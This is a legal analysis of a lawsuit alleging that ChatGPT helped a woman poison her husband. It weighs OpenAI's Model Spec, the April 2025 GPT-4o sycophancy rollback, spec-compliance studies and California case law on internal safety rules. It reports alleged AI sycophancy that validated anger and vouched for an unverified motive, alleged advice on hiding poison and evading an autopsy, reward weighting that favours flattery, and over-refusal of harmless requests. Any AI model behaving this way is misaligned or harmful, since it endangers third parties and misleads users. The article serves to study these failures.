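Gates can argue that the conversation as a whole revealed the user's intention, even without a confession. OpenAI told the model to consider context, the user's history where available, and the interests of third parties, among others, when interpreting instructions. When it was unclear whether a user had changed the subject, the model was supposed to lean toward treating the earlier context as still relevant. On this reading, months of anger at a husband followed by questions about a poison, a fatal amount, a way of hiding it and an autopsy add up to a warning, even if each message is harmless on its own.

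OpenAI's own examples also undercut the defense that ChatGPT only shared public facts. The model should refuse to calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for a user who wants help building one, but should do the calculation for a user who mentions such a bomb without any sign of wanting to build it. The formula is in school geometry books, so OpenAI wanted the model to withhold even public information once a user had shown a harmful purpose.

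Gates has a problem because his wife reportedly stated the opposite purpose, presenting herself as the target. OpenAI told the model to typically comply when intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, and to "never ask the user to clarify their intent" in order to decide whether to refuse. A careful pharmacist might have asked her what was going on, but ChatGPT was not supposed to ask for that reason.

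Her earlier messages don't clearly help James Gates either. His lawyers see a motive in them, but a woman who feared her husband would also complain about him for months before asking about poison and how he might hide it. The longer she had described her husband as a threat, the better her questions fit the story that she was in danger, so OpenAI's lawyers see the same messages as corroboration.

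It is also uncertain how much of that history the model had. OpenAI warned in the Spec that ChatGPT drops older parts of very long conversations and keeps the newest and most relevant messages. The reminder to "clear all convos" in the handwritten note suggests there were several conversations, and the model may have had no access to one while answering in another. In that case, any failure lay in ChatGPT's memory or OpenAI's monitoring, neither of which the Spec covers.

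On the reported facts, OpenAI probably has the better of the argument about this rule, at least up to the autopsy question. That could change quickly. One message in which Cheryl Gates talked about acting against her husband would make the innocent reading much harder to maintain for everything that followed. (OpenAI's sample reply to a user who simply announces a wish to shoot someone is to suggest talking to a trusted person or a professional, so the model was meant to respond to a stated threat even without a request for help.)

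**Try to prevent imminent real-world harm.** Even if ChatGPT was right to take her story at face value, its reply may still have been a bad one. In one of the Spec's examples, a user reports that someone is hanging around outside the house at night and won't leave, and the model should tell the user to call emergency services and explain how to stay safe. A woman whose husband may be poisoning her food needs the same kind of answer. She should stop eating what he prepares, see a doctor and contact the police or a domestic violence service. If ChatGPT discussed concealment and autopsies without giving any of this advice, it failed to protect her.

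OpenAI could reply that the harm wasn't imminent, since Cheryl Gates described something that might happen, or that the unquoted part of the answer did contain safety advice. Gates would have a more basic problem, which is that failing to protect her from an imaginary poisoning did not obviously cause a real poisoning of her husband. He could argue that a reply about hotlines and doctors would have redirected the conversation, but if she was lying about her fears, she had little reason to follow the advice.

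**Don't be sycophantic.** OpenAI wrote that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". The reply flattered Cheryl Gates, in the ordinary sense, by congratulating her on her question. It went further by vouching for her motive, which the model had no way of checking. The rule was a default, so a user could turn it off, but nothing in the coverage suggests that Gates asked for praise, and an unspoken liking for it would not have been enough.

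OpenAI can point out that its examples of sycophancy differ from the alleged replies. In the examples, the model praises a flawed definition or haiku, or says it likes whichever president the user likes. A reassuring opening for a frightened woman is fairly similar to the warm phrases OpenAI recommended in its mental health provision, such as telling users that it takes strength to reach out.

The reply probably broke the sycophancy rule in a minor way. This is the easiest breach for Gates to show from the quoted words of this exchange, but perhaps the least useful to him, because the praise gave her no information about poison. He could call the praise encouragement, which the illicit-behavior rule also forbids, but that argument would again depend on what she had revealed.

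### The marriage and the plan

The "echo chamber" allegation rests mostly on defaults and guidelines. In OpenAI's example of gentle pushback, a user believes that the Earth is flat. The model should state the scientific consensus, explain it if the user is interested, and otherwise keep its position without trying to persuade. ChatGPT could not correct Cheryl Gates in that way because it had only her side of the story. It could only have said that it was uncertain, as another guideline recommended.

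Other defaults favored sympathy. OpenAI told the model never to downplay a user's experience and, in discussions of mental health, to "never change or quit the conversation". In the same provision, it warned against unrealistic reassurance and against normalizing harmful behavior. A model could follow all of these instructions and still leave an unhappy person more convinced of her grievances. But Gates would have a good claim that ChatGPT breached the Spec if the logs show that it changed its assessment of her husband because she objected.

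If the logs contain the "personalized plan" that Law360 reports, no plausible reading of the Spec allows it. The Spec prohibited giving her detailed steps, whatever her reason for wanting them, and it also prohibited improving a plan she had drawn up herself. A claim of self-protection would not help, because protecting oneself from being poisoned does not require instructions for killing someone else and escaping detection. The plan would be the clearest breach in the case, but the coverage offers less evidence for it than for any other alleged breach.

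### What OpenAI said about the Spec's limits

OpenAI admitted that its production models did not yet fully follow the Spec and promised that it was continually bringing them closer. *SpecEval* also reports significant gaps between specifications and model behavior. The admission limits what a breach can prove, but it doesn't change what the Spec required.

OpenAI also wrote that the public version might omit details but was "fully consistent with our intended model behavior". That makes it difficult for the company to argue that its real rules were looser than the published ones. It could still argue that the Spec was never meant to prevent every harm, because OpenAI described it as only one part of its safety strategy, alongside testing and monitoring.

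Lawyers may also dispute two other passages in the overview. One of OpenAI's stated aims was to prevent its models from causing serious harm "to users or others", and James Gates, who was not the user, falls under "others". Another aim was to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. This makes it hard for OpenAI to claim that nobody there connected the model's behavior with lawsuits, but it doesn't show that the company agreed to be bound by the Spec.

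In its 2026 essay about the Spec, OpenAI wrote that this opening material should help resolve ambiguity in how the rules apply. Gates could use that to argue for the more protective reading of the illicit-behavior rule. OpenAI also wrote that the Spec contains some "public commitments", including one to optimize replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue. That sounds close to his complaint that OpenAI put engagement first, but the essay describes a later version of the Spec, so he would have to find an equivalent commitment in the version that applied in the summer of 2025.

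### What later versions changed

The version of 27 October 2025 kept the same aims in its overview. The most relevant change extended the rule against encouraging self-harm to cover delusions and mania. Under this rule, the model should acknowledge the user's feelings without reinforcing baseless beliefs. OpenAI also added a section intended to discourage isolation and emotional dependence on the assistant. Both are top-level rules. If they had applied in July, Gates could have based the echo-chamber allegation on something firmer than a default, but he would still have had to show that his wife's beliefs were delusions and that ChatGPT had reason to treat them that way.

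According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. As far as the model could tell, the statement that a husband might secretly feed his wife oleander was such a premise. The update also added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and removed outdated guidance for "pre-reasoning models", which answer without first working through the problem in a hidden draft. GPT-4o was one of these, so the current Spec no longer includes some guidance written for the kind of model that Gates blames.

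OpenAI reorganized the document on 29 October 2026, a week before he sued. Its announcement set out five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and instructions are usually the clearest signal of what a person wants. The other four are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, respecting people's agency, and showing care. OpenAI removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment for situations that no instruction covers.

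The reorganized Spec leaves the autopsy question more openly to judgment. Being faithful to what a frightened woman wants is a reason to answer, but minimizing harm is a reason for caution about the husband she describes, so a range of replies could be defended as a fair balance. OpenAI kept firm boundaries, and Mowshowitz found the hierarchy of authority fundamentally unchanged, so a murder plan is presumably still forbidden. Whether the rules on hazardous information and illicit behavior kept their 2025 wording is unconfirmed.

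None of these revisions can prove that a reply from July 2025 broke the Spec, and the law of evidence will determine whether a jury would hear about them at all. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs have argued that some of the revisions made ChatGPT less safe. People who sue over conversations after October 2026 may find it harder to point to a clear breach. The more OpenAI replaces specific instructions with values that a model has to weigh, the fewer replies will plainly violate a particular sentence of the Spec.

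## The April 2025 sycophancy failure and how far models follow their specifications

Ten weeks before Cheryl Gates allegedly began researching drugs, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was too agreeable. The company then explained in unusual detail how it had trained and tested the model. Its account matters to her husband's suit because it shows how a model can drift from the Model Spec without anyone intending it, and because it records what OpenAI knew about sycophancy by early May 2025.

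### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to OpenAI's focusing too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer explanation on 2 May.

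In its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. James Gates says ChatGPT did something similar to his wife.

### How a specification reaches a model

OpenAI first trains a base model on examples of ideal replies written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. When OpenAI chooses these signals, it considers whether replies follow the Model Spec, whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

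The weight of each reward signal therefore matters as much as the text of the Spec. In an example with invented numbers, a user asks whether her angry letter to her sister is fair. An honest reply scores 0.9 for following the Spec and 0.5 for pleasing the user, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the Spec counts for 80 percent of the reward, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, so training favors breaking the Spec even though its text hasn't changed.

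Something like this seems to have happened in April. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not say what that signal measured, so it is unclear whether user approval outweighed the Spec itself or some broader measure of quality.

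Even well-chosen rewards only make good replies more likely, so the same question can get a good answer one day and a bad one the next. OpenAI gave several reasons in 2026 why its production models still depart from the Spec. Training can lag behind a revision or accidentally teach the wrong behavior, and it can never cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, a model that learned to refuse questions containing the word "poison" would look safe in training but could mishandle a question about a garden plant.

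### Why OpenAI released it

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The automated tests looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the staff said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

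OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the update on the strength of favorable metrics despite a vague unease among its testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

A jury could reasonably find that decision careless, because OpenAI had recognized a risk, had not built a test for it, and overrode the people best placed to notice it. The *Raine* plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market. OpenAI's best answer is that the testers' complaint was too vague to act on and that the company corrected its mistake within days. Gates would also have to connect the decision to his own injury, which is difficult because OpenAI had withdrawn the update long before July.

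### What OpenAI knew by July

By 2 May, OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable replies, that its tests had missed the model's sycophancy, and that such behavior raises concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior. It also wrote that ChatGPT's memory of a user can make sycophancy worse. It said people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much a year earlier.

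These statements make it hard for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen ChatGPT hardening an angry user's view of her marriage. OpenAI has a stronger argument that it could not have foreseen a user poisoning her husband, although its own reference to impulsive and risky behavior weakens that argument a little.

The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behavior problems, even when users liked the model. California's rule against using later improvements to prove negligence should not exclude these promises from evidence, because OpenAI made them before the alleged poisonings. Gates will want to know whether OpenAI had kept them by July.

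The episode is much weaker evidence about the model that stayed in service. The withdrawn version was available for only a few days, and Cheryl Gates may never have used it unless some of her conversations about her marriage took place then. OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, but it may still have been sycophantic.

Better evidence comes from the system card, or safety report, for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users. So GPT-4o was still considerably more sycophantic that summer than a model OpenAI was able to build, and feasibility is one of the factors a jury weighs in *Barker*'s risk-benefit test.

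OpenAI could answer that the safer design, GPT-5, had drawbacks. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbots and delusional beliefs, reports that many users disliked GPT-5 and complained that it had forgotten their rapport. Altman responded by announcing that GPT-4o would return for paying users. Gates could use that decision against OpenAI, since the company put the more sycophantic model back into service after measuring the difference. That argument would help him only if his wife used GPT-4o after its return.

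### What agreeable replies do to people in a conflict

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how this kind of agreement affects people. They first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

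They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up one version of the chatbot to endorse the user's actions and another to disapprove of them. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25 percent more "in the right" than the others, and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined disputes.

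A single conversation produced this effect, and Cheryl Gates allegedly had months of them. But the study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from critical replies making people more apologetic. The researchers also measured attitudes and intentions toward everyday conflicts, and feeling justified in a quarrel is very different from planning a murder. An expert could use the study to support the claim that sycophancy can deepen a marital grievance, but it would not help much in showing that sycophancy caused a poisoning.

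In the same study, a warm, human-sounding style made no significant difference to how right people felt, which suggests that Gates should focus on what ChatGPT endorsed rather than on its friendly tone. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI did not weaken its influence on their judgment. This complicates a failure-to-warn claim, although labeling advice as AI-generated is different from warning users that the AI tends to take their side.

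Participants also rated the agreeable replies as better and were more likely to say they would come back. This helps explain why OpenAI's user trial failed to reveal the problem in April, since it in effect measured whether users enjoyed being agreed with.

### How often models break their specifications

Sycophancy is only one way a model can depart from its specification. Three groups of researchers have tried to measure compliance more broadly, and each used language models as graders.

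The Stanford study *SpecEval* tested 16 models from six developers. For OpenAI, it used 46 statements from the April 2025 Model Spec, the version current when James Gates fell ill, and generated 20 test prompts for each. A model from the same company judged whether each reply complied, on the reasoning that a developer's model should at least satisfy that developer's rules when judged by another of its models. OpenAI's model passed about 76 percent of the time, Anthropic's 82 percent and Google's 64 percent, each measured against its own company's document.

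The researchers chose prompts to draw out both good and bad replies, so these figures do not mean that a quarter of ChatGPT's ordinary replies broke the Spec. The graders also made mistakes, including on the rule about preventing imminent harm, which could matter in *Gates*. They marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR because the rule's wording recommended disclaimers and generic advice, even though the explanations served the rule's purpose.

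Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for situations in which the rules themselves give trouble. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as doing what a user asks and giving honest business advice. Twelve models answered, and three graders checked the replies of five OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, against the Model Spec. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, at least one of the five failed 24 percent of the time, but all five failed only 1.1 percent of the time. On requests where OpenAI's models disagreed sharply with each other, those figures rose to 82 and 5.1 percent. (A failure here includes replies that the graders found ambiguous.)

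When every model fails, the fault may lie in the Spec. The researchers found frequent tension between the rule to assume good intentions and the safety restrictions. The Spec gives the restrictions priority, but they do not list every danger, so a model still has to decide whether one of them applies. In one request, a user in danger wanted to build a weapon for self-defense. All of OpenAI's models refused, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The graders passed every response, so a reply can apparently comply with the Spec without helping a frightened user.

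The graders often disagreed with each other too. One flagged 48 percent of replies as problematic, while the other two flagged about 36 percent. Their agreement scored 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements came from different readings of the rules, not oversights. Expert witnesses in *Gates* could easily split the same way over the autopsy reply. The study is less useful on the poison questions, because safety filters blocked many of the most dangerous requests while the researchers were generating them.

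OpenAI published its own measurements of how well its models follow the Spec in March 2026. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 short test conversations covering 225 points in the Spec. Researchers reviewed each prompt by hand, and GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7. A reply counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7.

| Model | Replies that complied with the Spec |
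|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-4o came last overall and in almost every part of the Spec. It failed more than a quarter of OpenAI's own tests, a result Gates's lawyers would like to present to a jury. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the tests by importance or by how often such requests occur. They also judged GPT-4o against a later Spec than the one it was trained on, so some of its failures may concern rules that did not exist in July 2025. GPT-4o's ranking against the other models is more informative than its absolute score.

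The newer models are better but still imperfect. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October 2025 cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent. On the broader measure, the gains had leveled off by March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly below GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models and revised the Spec twice. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI has published comparable scores for them.

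### What a low rate means at ChatGPT's scale

A model could do far better than any of these scores and still break the Spec constantly. OpenAI counted 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each of them received only ten replies a week, ChatGPT would produce 5 billion replies. If one in 100,000 seriously broke the Spec, that would be 50,000 serious violations every week. Making the model ten times safer would still leave 5,000. (The ten replies and the violation rate are assumptions, chosen to make the sums easy.)

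As ChatGPT use grows, so does the number of Model Spec violations, unless the violation rate falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December. If people used ChatGPT equally often in both months, OpenAI would have had to cut its violation rate by about 65 percent to keep the number of violations the same.

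Risk also builds up for a single heavy user. If each reply has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule, someone who receives 1,000 replies has about a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one violation. This assumes that the replies are independent, which is doubtful in a long conversation because earlier messages influence each reply. A model that has already accepted one of a user's suspicions may be more likely to accept the next, an effect that short test conversations can easily miss.

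OpenAI can argue that no developer could prevent every bad reply among billions, so one bad reply is weak evidence of carelessness. Gates can answer that a company expecting thousands of serious violations a week can foresee that some will hurt people, and should build its monitoring accordingly.

### A rate or a transcript

Gates cannot win with a failure rate alone, because only the transcript can show what GPT-4o told his wife. But the transcript is limited evidence of a design defect, since a jury cannot tell from one conversation whether the reply was typical. Overall compliance scores do not settle that question either, because they also cover unrelated behavior. For example, one of OpenAI's test prompts checks whether a chatbot limited to one haiku at a time refuses to write three, and a model could fail that test but still answer questions about poisons safely.

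The useful figure would be the much narrower rate at which GPT-4o gave usable advice on hiding poison to people who said they feared being poisoned. No published study measures this, but Gates's experts could estimate it by sending his wife's messages to the same version of the model a hundred times. If 90 of the replies explained how to hide the poison, the problem would look like part of the design. If only one did, OpenAI could call it a rare failure, although the risk of a rare but deadly failure can still outweigh a design's benefits. For a fair test, the experts would need the original system prompt, any stored memories and the retired model, if OpenAI kept it.

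They would also have to test how the model responds to innocent users, because a model could avoid helping poisoners by refusing every question about poisonous plants. Excessive caution is a real problem, and Zhang and colleagues found models refusing harmless requests, including one for a study plan in synthetic biology. Gates would want to send the same messages to GPT-5 to show that a better design was feasible. If it protected the frightened user and withheld the advice on concealment, he would have a working example, though OpenAI could say that GPT-5 was not ready when he first fell ill in July.

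## How courts treat a company's own safety rules

Even if Gates obtains the full transcript and it shows a clear breach of the Model Spec, the judge would still have to decide whether the jury may see the Spec and what jurors may infer from it. California courts worked out most of the relevant law in cases about police officers, railways and hospitals.

### The police bulletins in *Dillenbeck*

On a wet afternoon in January 1962, Officer Abraham Weber was driving along Wilshire Boulevard in Los Angeles to a suspected bank robbery, with his siren and red lights on. At Hobart Avenue, where an office building partly blocked his view, he collided with Arthur Dillenbeck's car. Several witnesses said Dillenbeck had the green light, and several estimated Weber's speed at 40 to 60 miles per hour. Weber estimated it at 30. Dillenbeck died two days later, and his wife and son sued the city.

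The police department had issued training bulletins on emergency driving. In one, it advised officers to slow to about 15 miles per hour when crossing a blind intersection against a signal. Even by his own account, Weber drove at twice the recommended speed. The trial judge kept the bulletins from the jury, which found for the city by ten votes to two. The California Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968).

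The court reasoned that an employer's safety rule represents "an informed judgment as to the feasibility of certain precautions". The police department knew why its officers had to hurry and how dangerous that was, and it had settled on a compromise. That compromise can help jurors decide what a careful emergency driver would do. The court also held that an employee's failure to follow an employer's safety rule is some evidence of carelessness, whatever the rule requires.

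The city had argued that the bulletins were lessons, not rules. Justice Burke agreed in his dissent, noting that they were 1949 training sheets with cartoons on them. The majority thought the label unimportant and asked whether a directive showed, in enough detail, how the employer had balanced safety against efficiency. A guideline can pass this test even if it leaves room for discretion, but a rule that merely repeats the general duty to be careful can't, because the jury learns nothing new from it.

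OpenAI could make the city's argument by calling the Spec a description of its hopes for the model, but that would probably fail for the same reason. Under the rule on information hazards, for example, the model may state neutral facts but should withhold detailed steps, which is a fairly specific compromise between usefulness and safety. But the rule about preventing imminent harm without overstepping is closer to a general instruction to be careful. Hearsay is not much of an obstacle, because the Spec is OpenAI's own statement and Gates would be using it against OpenAI.

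The court's point about disobedient employees is harder to apply here because ChatGPT, unlike Weber, who ignored his instructions, is not an employee and cannot be careless. Gates would have to find a safety rule that someone at OpenAI broke, such as an internal requirement to run a particular test before a release. The Spec mostly describes how the model should behave, so OpenAI's testing and release procedures may be better evidence.

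Two years later, in *Grudt v. City of Los Angeles* (1970), the Supreme Court applied *Dillenbeck* to a police shooting. John Grudt, who was slightly hard of hearing, had failed to stop for plainclothes police in an unmarked car. Another plainclothes officer then tapped on his window with the muzzle of a shotgun, and that officer and his partner shot Grudt dead. They said he had driven at one of them, but a motorist testified that Grudt's car had not moved before the first shot. The department's manual allowed deadly force only to save someone from death or grave injury. The trial judge struck the manual from the evidence, reasoning that officers who fired on purpose could not have been negligent. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

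*Grudt* is closer to the Gates case than a traffic collision case is. The officers had to decide whether a frightened man was dangerous, and the rule set how much danger justified shooting. The Spec's illicit-behavior rule also depends on how the model interprets someone's intentions. The Supreme Court still let a jury consider the police rule, even though the facts were in dispute.

The court did not treat the department's rule as binding in either case. The rule's weight depends entirely on whether it persuades the jury. The employer can argue that the rule did not suit the occasion, or that it wrote the rule out of excessive caution. In *Dillenbeck*, the court's example of excessive caution was a bulletin telling officers to assume that all other motorists are partially deaf, inattentive and listening to the radio.

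### Why a breach raises no presumption of negligence

For a few years, some internal manuals similar to a company's had much greater legal force in California. In 1972 a Long Beach police officer answered a mistaken report of a burglary and shot Roland Peterson in the head as he ran from his own apartment. The officer had seen no weapon or violence. The department's manual allowed him to fire at a fleeing suspect only if he had reason to believe that the crime involved deadly force and that the suspect might soon kill or seriously injure someone. The trial judge found that the officer had broken the manual but still ruled for the city, because he thought the shooting was lawful under the Penal Code.

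In *Peterson v. City of Long Beach* (1979), the Supreme Court reversed by four votes to three. The majority treated the manual as a regulation of a public body because the city manager and police chief had issued it under their official powers and its wording was mandatory. A breach therefore triggered the Evidence Code's rebuttable presumption of negligence.

The legislature has since undone this for most government manuals. Under section 669.1, which FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code* reproduces, a manual for public employees counts as a regulation only if the government formally adopted it as a regulation, statute or ordinance. The section does not affect whether a jury may see the manual, so *Dillenbeck* remained good law. In *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol* (2001), the California Supreme Court confirmed that jurors may weigh a police manual as ordinary evidence.

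OpenAI's Model Spec would not have qualified even under *Peterson*, because OpenAI is not a public body. It would be strange to give a company's published rules more legal force than a police chief's rules on when officers may shoot.

A legislature could change this by making developers file their rules with a regulator. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes requiring a record of how long an AI system may operate before reassessment, how closely its operator must monitor it, and what replaces it if something goes wrong. An operator that ran the system past its reassessment deadline would breach a legal duty, much as an airline does when it flies a plane without the maintenance its certificate requires. An injured person could then rely on negligence per se.

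California has taken a small step in this direction. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But the alleged poisonings happened before the act took effect, and it concerns catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The group it protects probably doesn't include a husband in Charlotte.

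Plaintiffs in chatbot cases have had to look for ordinary statutes instead. Rinkerman (2026) notes in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* that the negligence per se claim in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* survived a motion to dismiss because the plaintiff based it on a Florida law against the sexual exploitation of children online. No comparable law has appeared in coverage of Gates's complaint.

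### When a company asks more of itself than the law does

Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart in Carmel, Indiana. The store's manual required employees to clean up spills at once and never leave one unattended, though several managers testified that the manual did not apply outdoors. The trial judge told jurors that a violation of the manual tended to show the degree of care "recognized by Wal-Mart as ordinary care". The jury assessed her damages at $600,000 but found her 30 percent at fault, which reduced the award to $420,000.

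In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a jury instruction about Wal-Mart's manual was wrong for two reasons. First, a company may demand more of its staff than it thinks ordinary care requires, or may have a rule for reasons unrelated to safety, such as keeping the store attractive. Second, even if the manual expressed Wal-Mart's opinion of ordinary care, that opinion was irrelevant because the standard is objective. A company therefore can't defend carelessness by saying it thought it was being careful, and it doesn't raise the legal standard for itself by aiming higher than the law requires.

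The court also liked that this approach "encourages following the best practices without necessarily establishing them as a legal norm". Indiana judges have continued to apply it. A later decision in Indiana Courts (2010) faulted an instruction that would have let jurors find a school negligent simply because it had not, for instance, put together a first aid team.

*Wright* and *Dillenbeck* agree on most things, though lawyers sometimes present them as opposites. Both courts treat a company's rule as admissible but not conclusive. In *Wright*, Wal-Mart had agreed to let the jury see the manual and objected only to what the judge said about it. The courts disagree about what a company's rule shows about ordinary care. In California, a jury may start by assuming that careful people do what the rule requires, and the company can then explain that it was being extra cautious. In Indiana, a judge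 may not suggest to jurors that the rule shows what the company considers ordinary care.

OpenAI's lawyers would therefore have to explain the purpose of each rule separately in a California court. They could plausibly say that OpenAI discourages flattery partly because it annoys users and makes answers less useful, which is similar to wanting a clean store. They could not easily say the same about the rule against detailed instructions for harmful acts, which has no obvious purpose except safety. *SpecEval*'s finding about CPR also helps OpenAI. If graders can mark a model down for explaining how to save a life, then some breaches of the Spec are sensible behavior.

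The wording of the jury instruction could matter as much as the Spec itself. In *Vallas v. City of Chula Vista* (1976), another police shooting case, the trial judge told jurors that the department's firearms rules were "not conclusive" and that they should give the rules whatever weight they thought right. USLAW, a network of defense firms, advises defense lawyers to ask for an instruction that internal policies "are not the standard of care", especially if the plaintiff's expert plans to say they are.

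Plaintiffs' lawyers emphasize when a company wrote its rules. Watkins (2008), in *The admissibility of a defendant's written policies and procedures as evidence*, quotes Justice Mosk's view that a hospital's policies can be more reliable than its expert witnesses, because the hospital wrote the policies before anybody sued. OpenAI likewise wrote the April 2025 Model Spec before it was sued over a conversation about oleander.

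A company can also use its own policy in its defense. Watkins describes *Jutzi v. County of Los Angeles* (1988), in which a patient complained that an emergency physician had treated an orthopedic injury. The hospital introduced its written policy allowing this, and the Court of Appeal held that the evidence was proper. OpenAI could likewise use the rule "Assume best intentions" to show that it had thought about frightened users and decided in advance to answer them. Gates can't expect the jury to see only the parts of the Spec that help him. But the rule would not settle the matter for OpenAI either, because a policy can itself be unreasonable.

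### What the Spec could prove in *Gates*

Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported negligence and product liability decisions and found that courts consistently resist treating standards as decisive. Hurwitz and Lu also sort the cases by what a party uses a standard to prove, such as breach, feasibility or knowledge. This distinction is useful for the Model Spec, which could be strong evidence on one of these questions and almost worthless on another.

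*Dillenbeck* most directly supports using a company's safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, but a bad reply alone is weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI was careless. Gates would need to connect the reply to a decision, for example by showing that OpenAI's tests had revealed the same failure and that the company kept the model in service without fixing it. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats a developer's choice of training constraints, the strength of its safeguards and its use of human oversight as evidence of whether the developer took reasonable care.

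The Spec is probably most useful for showing that OpenAI foresaw the risk. OpenAI wrote a rule against helping people commit violence, so it can hardly deny having thought of the danger, even if the rule was extra cautious or no model could follow it. *Operational Agency* cites cases in which manufacturers' internal risk assessments served as evidence of hazards the manufacturers knew or could have known about, and the Spec could serve in the same way. In *Dillenbeck*, the court said that jurors should judge an officer who knew how badly sirens carry around corners against a careful person with the same knowledge. If Gates can show that OpenAI knew more than other companies about how its models fail, the jury may expect more care from it.

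Foreseeing a danger does not prove carelessness, since every carmaker foresees crashes. OpenAI can also argue that it foresaw violent users in general but not one who claimed to be the victim, although the shoplifting example in its Spec suggests that it had considered people who lie about their reasons.

The saw company's published rule was good evidence that its switch was a feasible safer design. The court found "informed judgment" about feasibility in the police bulletins, which officers could follow simply by slowing down to 15 miles per hour. Parts of the Spec may lack that judgment, because a developer can write down a rule that nobody knows how to make a language model follow reliably.

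Gates can still use the Spec to describe the safer design if he has other evidence that the design was achievable. GPT-5's results on sycophancy are such evidence, and a replay of his wife's messages on several models would be better. Under the risk-benefit test, OpenAI would then need to explain why a model that followed the Spec more closely would have been impractical or less useful.

The Spec is likely to be weakest as evidence of what consumers expect, because few ChatGPT users have read it. There are no reports that James Gates has claimed to have read it before he fell ill. He could argue that OpenAI's public statements shaped what people generally believe about chatbots, through news coverage and word of mouth, but he would need survey evidence or something similar. Published statements matter more in a different kind of claim, where a state alleges that a company misled consumers.

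**A protective task that OpenAI took on.** Under section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, someone who undertakes to provide services for another can owe a duty to a third person whom those services should protect. In *Artiglio v. Corning Inc* (1998), women with silicone breast implants tried to use this rule against Dow Chemical. Dow Chemical had never made or sold the implants, but from the 1940s it had tested the toxicity of silicones for their manufacturer, Dow Corning, which it half owned.

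The California Supreme Court ruled for Dow Chemical. It held that a defendant must have specifically undertaken the task it is accused of performing badly, and that by testing various silicones in the 1950s, Dow Chemical had not undertaken to guarantee the safety of every later silicone product. In 1975 Dow Chemical had also gained a right to inspect Dow Corning's manufacturing, but there was no sign that it had promised to run tests or had run any. Justice Mosk dissented, arguing that a company that studied silicones for medical use could foresee harm to people who later had silicones inside their bodies.

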